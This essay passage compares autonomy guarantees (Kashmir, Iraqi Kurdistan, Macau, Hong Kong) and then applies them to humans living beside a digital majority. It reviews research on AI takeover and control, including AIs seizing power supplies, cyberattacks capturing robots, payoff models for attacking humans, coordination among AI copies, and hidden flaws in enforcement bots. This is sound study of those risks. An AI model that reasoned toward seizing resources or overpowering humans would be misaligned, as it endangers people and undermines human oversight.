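Jammu and Kashmir, a mainly Muslim state in the Himalayas, joined India in 1947 and ceded control only of defence, foreign affairs and communications. Article 370 of India's constitution recorded these limits. India's president could extend other parts of the constitution to Jammu and Kashmir with the state government's agreement, but could end Article 370 only on the recommendation of the state's constituent assembly. The assembly dissolved itself in 1957 without making that recommendation.

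India's central governments eroded Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy long before they ended it. They dismissed the state's elected leader in 1953, and successive presidential orders then applied most of India's constitution to the state, usually with the consent of state governments that depended on Delhi. In August 2019, Delhi was ruling the state directly, so there was no elected state government. Ending the state's autonomy under Article 370 required a recommendation from its constituent assembly. With the consent of the governor Delhi had appointed, the president ordered that "constituent assembly" in the article now meant the state's legislature. India's parliament was exercising that legislature's powers, so it made the recommendation itself. The government then divided the state into two territories under central control.

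A Hong Kong lawyer would recognise the technique of changing a promise by redefining its words. In December 2023, India's Supreme Court, which the government does not control, held that the government could not use a definition to avoid the procedure for ending Article 370. But the judges also held unanimously that the article was temporary and that the president could end it without any recommendation. The revocation therefore stood without the local consent that had looked like the strongest protection in the text.

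The case of Jammu and Kashmir suggests that an independent court might not have saved Hong Kong's autonomy. A court enforces the text as its judges read it, and national judges may read it much as the national government does. India's Supreme Court did press for elections in Jammu and Kashmir, which took place in 2024, but the territory had not regained statehood by the end of 2025.

Iraqi Kurdistan has its own army, the Peshmerga, and none of the other regions had one on a comparable scale. The Peshmerga held the region from 1991 with American air protection, and Iraq's 2005 constitution recognised both the region and its forces. The constitution also requires the region's consent, including a local referendum, for any amendment that reduces the region's powers.

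In September 2017, about 93 per cent of voters in Iraqi Kurdistan's referendum backed independence. Within weeks, Iraqi troops and allied militias retook the oil city of Kirkuk and other disputed areas. The Peshmerga, the Kurdish forces, answered to two rival parties, and many of one party's units withdrew without fighting. The United States, which had armed both sides against Islamic State, did not intervene.

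Baghdad has since gained more through court rulings. In February 2022 the Federal Supreme Court struck down the law under which the Kurds ran their own oil industry. In 2024 it cut the number of seats in the regional parliament and ordered Baghdad to pay the region's public employees directly. The region's veto over constitutional amendments did not help, because none of these changes required an amendment.

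Kurdish forces seem to have protected the Kurdistan Region's existence better than its powers. Baghdad took land outside the region's recognised borders and control over much of the region's money, but it did not abolish the regional government or occupy the regional capital. In 1984, China would not have accepted any terms that gave Hong Kong an army.

### Macau

The central government made Macau nearly the same promise it made Hong Kong, with no stronger means of enforcement. Macau passed its own security law in 2009. The Standing Committee has interpreted Macau's Basic Law once, in 2011, on how to change the election rules. Macau has no equivalent of Hong Kong's Security Office. By a simple count of interventions, Macau's autonomy has lasted better than Hong Kong's.

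Macau has also had weaker checks on government to lose than Hong Kong. Residents directly elect only 14 of its 33 legislators, and its highest court has never struck down a law. Good relations with Beijing preserved the city's institutions but did not protect its few opposition politicians. In July 2025, police arrested Au Kam San, a former pro-democracy legislator, in the first arrest under Macau's national security law.

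### Counting the years

Adding up the years each arrangement lasted and counting the complete losses is fairer than listing successes and failures, because in such a list Tibet's eight years and Kashmir's 69 would be the same result. The totals use whole years up to 2026 and count South Tyrol from 1948, when Italy enacted the region's first autonomy statute.

| Group | Years of autonomy | Complete losses | Losses per 100 years |
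|---|---|---|---|
| Elected central government (Åland, South Tyrol, Kashmir, Kurdistan) | 273 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Unelected central government (Macau, Tibet, Eritrea) | 45 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Outside guarantor (Åland, South Tyrol, Eritrea) | 193 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No outside guarantor (the other four) | 125 | 2 | 1.6 |

A democratic central government appears to matter more than a guarantor. The apparent benefit of a guarantor almost disappears if Åland's years since 1946 are moved to the group without one, where they arguably belong, because the last two rates then become 0.9 and 1.0. The seven cases are also well-known examples, not a random sample, and include only three complete losses. The figures are useful mainly as a warning about how much one coding decision can change the results.

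### What follows when autonomy ends

Larger studies avoid the problem of hand-picked examples, but most of them measure separatism or violence instead of how long autonomy lasts.

Siroky and Cuffe's *Lost Autonomy, Nationalism and Separatism* compares 324 ethnic groups in more than 100 countries at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. Earlier research had usually divided groups into those with and without autonomy. Siroky and Cuffe also separate groups that never had autonomy from those that lost it, because groups that lost it have a grievance and often still have the leaders and networks they built while governing themselves. A government that has taken autonomy away will also find it harder to make a believable new offer.

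In the raw data, groups that had lost autonomy were 75 per cent more likely to have a separatist movement than groups that were still autonomous. The main statistical model adjusts for the group's geographical concentration, foreign support, national income and other factors. Its coefficient of 1.90 means losing autonomy multiplies the odds of separatism by about 6.7. If an autonomous group had a 20 per cent chance of a separatist movement, a similar group that had lost its autonomy would have about a 63 per cent chance. Whether the country was a democracy made no statistically significant difference.

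The main weakness of Siroky and Cuffe's argument is that separatism can also cause a government to revoke autonomy. To address this, they check the order of events and use several statistical methods. They also argue that if separatism came first, groups without autonomy should be less separatist, because they would have lost the capacity to organise. That is hard to reconcile with their own theory, in which this capacity largely survives. Their coding is also sometimes rough. For example, they date Tibet's loss of autonomy to 1949, a year before the Chinese invasion and ten years before Beijing dissolved the Tibetan government.

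Germann and Sambanis (2020), in *Political Exclusion, Lost Autonomy, and Escalating Conflict over Self-Determination*, use better data on peaceful movements. They identify 464 movements for self-rule between 1945 and 2012, two-thirds of which never turned violent, and match 289 to a separate dataset on ethnic groups' political power. They study the start of a peaceful claim separately from its escalation to war, with one observation per group per year.

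| | Lost autonomy in the past two years | All other observations |
|---|---|---|
| Began a peaceful claim | 7.6% (13 of 171) | 0.8% (179 of 23,516) |
| Existing peaceful claim turned violent | 20% (14 of 69) | 2% (145 of 6,616) |

After adjusting for other factors, the risk of a new claim still rises from 0.8 to 7 per cent, and the risk of violence from 2 to 12 per cent. Older losses of autonomy are associated with new claims but not clearly with violence. The numbers in the first column are small, and Germann and Sambanis say they cannot show causation.

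Hong Kong might not count as a loss of autonomy in Germann and Sambanis's study. According to their appendix, they code major losses and leave out cases where a government reduced a region's autonomy without fully revoking it. They also count the annexation of independent states, such as Estonia in 1940, which is very different from breaking a promise of autonomy.

Open separatism practically vanished from public view in Hong Kong after 2020, though it should have grown if the pattern applied there. The theory depends on leaders and organisations surviving the loss of autonomy, but Hong Kong's leaders went to prison or abroad and its organisations disbanded within a few years. The city's activists also had no foreign government willing to arm them, and foreign support is one of the strongest predictors in Siroky and Cuffe's model. The grievance may well exist, but people cannot safely express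 it.

### Does autonomy keep the peace?

Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues (2015) studied politically relevant ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2009 and found that regional autonomy and a share in national government both reduced the risk of a first conflict. The benefit of autonomy was much less clear for groups that had already fought the government. Juon and Bochsler (2023), in *The Wrong Place at the Wrong Time?*, cite the study as evidence that autonomy alone may be too little after a conflict. Schulte, in *Peace through Self-Determination*, concludes from it that autonomy fails because it comes too late, not because it is the wrong kind of reform.

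Governments do not grant autonomy at random, which complicates all such research. If they offer it mostly to groups they expect to rebel, a simple comparison of groups with and without autonomy will understate how much autonomy reduces the risk of rebellion.

*Territorial Autonomy and the Trade-Off between Civil and Communal Violence* (Juon 2024) covers all multi-ethnic countries from 1989 to 2019 and measures each region's autonomy by its powers over policy, money and political offices. Groups in highly autonomous regions were less likely to fight the central government, even if they did not control the regional government. But autonomy raised the risk of violence between ethnic groups inside the region, especially where their influence in the national government was unequal. A local majority can use its new powers to keep land and jobs for itself.

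Juon uses an additional statistical method to check that governments' tendency to grant autonomy where they expect violence does not explain the results. The study has more basic limits when applied to Hong Kong, because its main analysis compares levels of autonomy without examining the effects of changing them, and it measures fighting between organised groups. A government that removes elected legislators and jails newspaper editors without a civil war would barely show up in the data.

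Juon and Bochsler study periods when the central government is changing, such as when a country becomes a democracy, suspends its constitution or gains independence. Using data from 1946 to 2017, they find that autonomous groups were more likely during these periods to mobilise, to win concessions and, when they won none, to turn to violence. A group cannot be sure that new rulers will keep the old promise of autonomy, so it has reason to act while those rulers are still weak. The effect was smaller for groups with a place in the central government. This resembles Fearon's argument that shifting power can make a minority act early, although the central regime Hong Kong faced was stable and getting stronger.

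### Rigid constitutions

Amat and Rodon (2021), in *Institutional Commitment Problems and Regional Autonomy*, come closest to testing entrenchment. They argue that a federal bargain protects a minority only if the majority cannot easily change it. Their data cover regions in 13 democracies, with one observation per region from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s. They measure autonomy by the share of a region's spending funded from its own revenue. They score constitutions from 1, if an ordinary majority can amend them, to 4, if amendment needs more than a two-thirds majority or an equally demanding procedure.

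One of their models estimates the size of the effect across 185 regions in ten countries. In federal countries with a constitutional rigidity score of 3, the share of spending that regions funded themselves was about 32 percentage points lower where a national minority formed the local majority. At a score of 4, the gap disappeared. (These figures are calculated from the published coefficients.) In non-federal countries, the gap was about 30 points however rigid the constitution was.

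Federalism and rigidity are features of whole countries, so the study's 185 regions provide only about ten independent cases, all from one period. Its measure of autonomy is also narrow. Hong Kong pays for its own spending and sends no taxes to Beijing, so it would score close to the maximum both before and after 2020.

More fundamentally, the study includes no authoritarian governments. A harder procedure for amending a constitution restrains politicians only if they feel bound by it, and in the countries studied they generally follow it. Hong Kong's Basic Law had fairly demanding rules for local consent to changes in the city's elections, and they worked until Beijing stopped using them.

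### Studies of survival

Schulte quotes a complaint that researchers are still arguing about whether autonomy is good or bad instead of explaining how stable and long-lasting it is. In *Divided We Stand*, Hale studies the survival of the state as a whole. But a region can lose its autonomy while the state survives, as in India.

Anderson and Costa (2016), in *Survival of the Fittest*, use a dataset of ethnic autonomy arrangements since 1945. They find that these arrangements survive more often than not, and are most likely to survive when their internal structure keeps bargaining power balanced between the centre and the region. The result holds after adjusting for the country's level of democracy and for differences in wealth. They conclude that better design can improve an arrangement's chances at any given level of democracy.

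This is the most encouraging finding for people who draft autonomy agreements. By its standard, Hong Kong's Basic Law was badly designed, since nearly every final power lies with Beijing. But a balanced structure may result from balanced power. Baghdad accepted a Kurdish veto in 2005, when the Kurds had an army and American backing. If the same conditions produce both the balanced text and its survival, copying the text elsewhere will do little to protect autonomy.

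Schulte argues instead that success depends on whether the majority and the minority come to recognise each other as belonging to the same country. Leaders must first accept autonomy as the best deal available, then learn to cooperate, and their followers may gradually do the same. Schulte counts Åland and South Tyrol among the successes and Jammu and Kashmir among the failures. This explanation fits the long quiet in Åland better than any theory of enforcement does, since neither side has needed to enforce much. But it is hard to test, because the two groups are more likely to recognise each other this way where autonomy is already working.

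Studies of autonomy and civil war reach contradictory results mainly because researchers measure different aspects of self-government, according to a University of East Anglia summary of a study in the journal *World Development*. In *Ethnofederalism and the Management of Ethnic Conflict*, Anderson (2016) finds that where federations based on ethnic regions collapsed, generally no other arrangement could plausibly have succeeded, so choosing an arrangement that later failed was not necessarily a mistake.

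### Democracy or enforcement?

Several studies suggest that democracy in the central state matters a great deal to territorial autonomy. Ackrén (2009), in *Conditions for Different Autonomy Regimes in the World*, identifies it as the underlying necessary condition for such autonomy to arise. Neudorfer, Theuerkauf and Wolff find that self-government reduces conflict most in countries that are at least minimally democratic and elect their legislatures by proportional representation. Neither finding concerns how long autonomy lasts, and Hong Kong and Macau show that an authoritarian state can at least create substantial autonomy.

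Part of the association between democracy and lasting autonomy comes from how scholars define autonomy. Barter points out that some consider it possible only in democracies and call the authoritarian version a sham, so they rarely study it. A researcher who leaves out authoritarian cases cannot test whether autonomy lasts longer under democracy. Leaving out Hong Kong from 1997 to 2020 would be a serious omission, because its courts regularly ruled against the government and its press was free.

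The larger difficulty is that democracy usually brings some independent enforcement. Finland's government obeys its courts, can lose elections and has to explain itself to a free press. Researchers who find that democracy protects autonomy may be measuring the effect of courts and a free press. In South Tyrol, the effects of democracy and outside enforcement are also hard to separate, because Italy returned to democracy and made its promise to Austria within a few years.

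The most useful comparisons are Eritrea and Kashmir, because each had either an outside guarantor or an elected central government, but not both. Eritrea had an outside guarantor but an unelected central government, and lost its autonomy in ten years. Kashmir had an elected central government and an independent court but no outside guarantor, and lost its autonomy after 69 years. Neither safeguard was enough to preserve autonomy, although democracy may have slowed its loss.

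Democracy gives a small region more leverage when national parties need its votes, which helps explain why it protected South Tyrol better than Kashmir. Italian governments often have thin majorities, and South Tyrol's main party has traded its few votes in parliament for concessions. In 2019 Jammu and Kashmir elected six of the 543 members of India's lower house. The governing party, which had promised for decades to abolish Article 370, won 303 seats and did not need any of the six.

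Hong Kong's deputies have never had this kind of leverage, because the National People's Congress does not have close votes. A democratic China might have kept its promise of autonomy more faithfully, but it might also have elected a nationalist majority that resented the city's privileges. Hong Kong would then have needed the courts and guarantors it lacked in 2020.

A better test would follow every autonomy arrangement, including those in authoritarian states, from the year it began until it ended or the study closed. Each year, researchers would record who could interpret the terms, who commanded the police and whether an outside state had the means and motive to act. They would have to do this without knowing the outcome, because it is easy to decide in hindsight that a guarantor was never serious. Even then, few regions would have strong enforcement under an authoritarian central government,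 since such governments seldom agree to those terms.

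## What the case can say about humans beside a digital majority

Hong Kong relied on a promise that Beijing could interpret for itself and that nobody could force Beijing to keep. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have begun to consider a future in which all of humanity might be in a similar position. Their work concerns *digital minds*, which usually means computer systems capable of subjective experience. In the scenario considered here, digital minds outnumber humans and hold most of the power (a digital majority), and a constitution guarantees humans certain rights, a share of resources or a territory of their own.

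No published work appears to use Hong Kong to test this idea, so the comparison below is an inference from the city's record, and much of it is speculative.

### How soon and how many

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields in February and March 2025. The median participant saw a 20 per cent chance that digital minds would exist by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Asked to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040, participants gave a median estimate that digital minds would match the combined welfare capacity (roughly, the capacity to fare well or badly) of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who already think digital minds are likely or important.

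*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves aside whether they are conscious. By that definition, there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the plausible range covers several orders of magnitude. Most would probably be virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters.

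These forecasts estimate how many digital minds there may be, not how much power they would have. A billion virtual friends would outnumber the population of Europe, but they would not govern anyone if they owned nothing and a company could delete them. To gain power, digital minds would also need votes, property or control of weapons. Caviola and Saad's participants expected public support for giving digital minds full civil rights to stay limited in the first decade.

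### A small share of a very large economy

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how a digital majority could arise under ordinary democratic principles. People can copy software as fast as they can supply the hardware to run it, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a lifetime. Under one person, one vote, they would control taxes, welfare payments and property law. If everyone received the same basic income, it could fall below what a human needs to survive, because a digital mind may live on much less. An Arb Research critique, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, replies that governments already pay more to disabled people because their needs are greater, and few people call that discrimination.

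Shulman and Bostrom's compromise gives 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. They suggest that humans might find this at least 90 per cent as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If it grew a millionfold, for example, the human share would be a hundred times everything humanity produces today. The Arb Research critic objects that Shulman and Bostrom do not explain why the other 99.99 per cent would be worth so little to humans. Bostrom had suggested in an earlier paper that people in such a world might find new and very expensive ways to be happy.

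Shulman and Bostrom think the division itself is an easier problem than stopping either side from trampling the other later. They propose creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. They mention disabled people, white rhinos and the British Royal Family as precedents for protecting a minority that is expensive to support.

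*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a later list of tentative proposals, adds that a society able to mass-produce minds loyal to any cause must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who creates such minds. Otherwise, whoever could afford the most copies would win every election.

### Trade as a reason for peace

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts with a model of conflict between humans and AIs. Each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each.

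Salib and Goldstein argue that a law against deleting AIs would not reliably solve this. Such a right burdens humans and gives them little in return, so AIs would expect humans to withdraw it when that became convenient. The two sides also cannot rely on a contract not to attack, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Each small trade earns each side 3, so after 1,667 trades the total is more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. If the two sides value later trades less, they need more trades to pass 5,000. Salib and Goldstein say this is in general the only effect, which is not quite right, because the total never exceeds 5,000 if each trade is worth 99.94 per cent or less of the one before. But it is fairly easy to stay above that percentage if the two sides make millions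 of trades a day.

Salib and Goldstein write about rights that humans might give to AIs. With a digital majority the roles are reversed, and their argument becomes discouraging for humans. A constitution that only protects human land and lives gives the majority nothing in return, so it is the kind of promise Salib and Goldstein consider least credible. A constitution that supports trade is more credible, but only while humans have something to sell.

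Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay valuable for a long time, even if AIs become better than humans at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, humans would be competing for the resource it needed most, and it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if human labour becomes worthless.

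*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose their influence without any attack. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if the constitution doesn't change.

### Does a shared law help?

The economist Robin Hanson argues that a law both sides accept matters more than shared values. In "Prefer Law to Values", an October 2009 essay that Hanania lists in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson compares future humans to people choosing a country to retire to. Such retirees would care more about whether the locals respected their property than about the locals' opinions. Hanson thinks the arrangement could last if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans. Hanson's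 later *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people already use trade, contracts and treaties to live peacefully with others very different from themselves.

The abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture, challenges this. Humans value fixed rules partly because they forget things, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Advanced AI systems may lack these weaknesses, and would then have less reason to value the rule of law.

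Hong Kong gives Hanson some support, because it kept the commercial law that mainland companies also relied on while losing contested elections. But Beijing's profit from the city's finance industry explains this equally well.

Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably do not need political rights, because foreign companies and non-citizens generally keep their property and contracts without a vote. Hong Kong since 2020 shows what the same arrangement might mean for humans. They could be rich and secure in their ordinary business, but unable to choose or criticise the government that guaranteed that security.

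### The comparison, feature by feature

The last column shows how each feature would affect a written guarantee for humans, compared with Hong Kong's.

| Feature | Hong Kong | Humans beside a digital majority | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final interpretation and force | Beijing has both | The majority probably has both | Just as weak |
| Economic value of the weaker party | Fell, but finance stayed useful | Could fall to almost nothing | Weaker |
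| Cost of leaving it alone | Mostly political | Perhaps a tiny share of resources | Stronger |
| Values of the stronger party | Beyond Hong Kong's control | Humans may shape them beforehand | Stronger, if this works |
| Unity of the stronger party | One central government | Perhaps many rival groups | Stronger, if they need common rules |
| Openness to inspection | Secret | Perhaps readable | Stronger, if humans can do the checking |
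| Speed of change | Human | Perhaps thousands of times faster | Weaker |
| Outside help and escape | Some | Perhaps none | Weaker |

### Interpretation and security

If digital minds ran the courts and the police, humans would have no more power to enforce their constitution than Hong Kong has to enforce the Basic Law. Having human judges would help only if someone stronger carried out their rulings.

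A human territory's autonomy would also need a security exception. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers, because an owner could secretly create, imprison or torture minds there. The digital majority would therefore have a legitimate reason to inspect a human territory, much as Beijing had a legitimate interest in national security. In Hong Kong, Beijing and the local government came to treat elections, newspapers and petitions as national security matters.

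A very powerful digital majority could still have something to fear from humans, because humans with enough computers might be able to create new digital minds hostile to the existing ones. This is speculative, but it would give even a well-meaning majority a reason to restrict human freedom.

### Value and cost

Hong Kong stayed useful to Beijing as a place to raise foreign capital even as its economy shrank relative to the mainland's. Humans may have no equivalent service to offer a digital majority, and in that respect their position could become considerably worse than Hong Kong's.

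However, a digital majority might give up very little by leaving humans alone. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, half of the remaining 80 per cent, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. Suppose instead that a digital majority is certain to win and that the war would destroy only 1 per cent. It would get 99 per cent by fighting and 99.99 per cent by letting humans keep Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 per cent, so it should choose peace.

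This result is encouraging, but it assumes the majority wants only resources. A majority that saw humans as a threat, as Beijing saw Hong Kong's protesters, would still have a motive to intervene however small the human share was. The cost of an attack could also fall below 0.01 per cent. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a cyberattack can capture robots and computers intact, whereas a conventional war would destroy them.

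### Values and unity

The most hopeful difference from Hong Kong's case is that humans will build the first digital minds. Britain and Hong Kong had to deal with a Chinese government whose aims they had not chosen. If developers could reliably create minds that wanted to protect humans, a guarantee to humans might last without much enforcement, as Åland's autonomy has.

Salib and Goldstein, however, assume that nobody yet knows how to give AI systems the intended goals reliably. Even if the first digital minds cared about humans, later generations might not. Hong Kong had the same problem with Deng's successors, and digital minds might replace one another much faster than Chinese leaders do.

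A constitution would matter most if some digital minds care about humans and others don't, or if most care a little. If developers completely succeed in making digital minds care about humans, it will mostly record what those minds already want to do. Nobody with power will have a reason to obey it if developers fail completely.

Disagreement among digital minds could also help humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a social contract under which AIs own their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power they need. If one AI tried to seize control, the other digital minds and the humans would share an interest in stopping it. In Weingast's terms, these groups could use the contract's text to judge when to resist together. Hong Kong never had a powerful faction within the Chinese state that would defend the city's autonomy to protect itself.

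But digital minds may be much more united than people. Bostrom and Shulman expect that developers could produce populations of copies with identical goals, some of them willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Salib and Goldstein warn that the incentives for peace they describe could break down if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. Rival groups of digital minds might also agree to leave humans out of their legal protections. Settlers in many colonies enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

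### Checking the promise

Outsiders can only infer Beijing's intentions, but humans might be able to examine a digital mind's motives directly. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AI systems that people or digital minds would build to enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, or the less skilled side could design it and the more skilled side inspect it.

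Bostrom and Shulman also explain how each method could fail. If the two sides build the bot together, the more skilled side might hide a flaw that the other cannot find. If the less skilled side designs the bot, the result may not be capable enough. Humans beside a digital majority would be the less skilled side in both cases, so they would have to build and test the bot early, while they still understood the technology and had some bargaining power.

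The bot would also need control over enough force to stop a breach. Otherwise, it could only report the breach, though very reliably. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise any autonomous AI military. If humans kept a real veto over such a force, they would have something close to independent enforcement, which Hong Kong never had.

### Fast clocks and no exit

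Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a fifty-year guarantee would have to last through 50,000 years of the digital majority's experience. They conclude that humans would need "ultra-stable" protections. If wars or mass seizures of property happened once in every 200 years of digital experience, there would be one about every ten calendar weeks. Politics would probably not speed up quite that much, since factories and power stations would still take time to build, but a constitution that depends on each new generation's goodwill would face many more tests than Hong Kong's did.

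Humans might also have no outside state to help them. Foreign penalties did not restore Hong Kong's autonomy, so for a human territory the lack of such help may matter less. Having nowhere to flee is more serious, because leaving protected many of Beijing's critics. Space may not provide a refuge either. Bostrom and Shulman expect most future resources to lie there, and a society that reached them first could grow until the others were powerless. A rival digital society might take in refugees or defend the humans left behind, but only if it had its own reasons.
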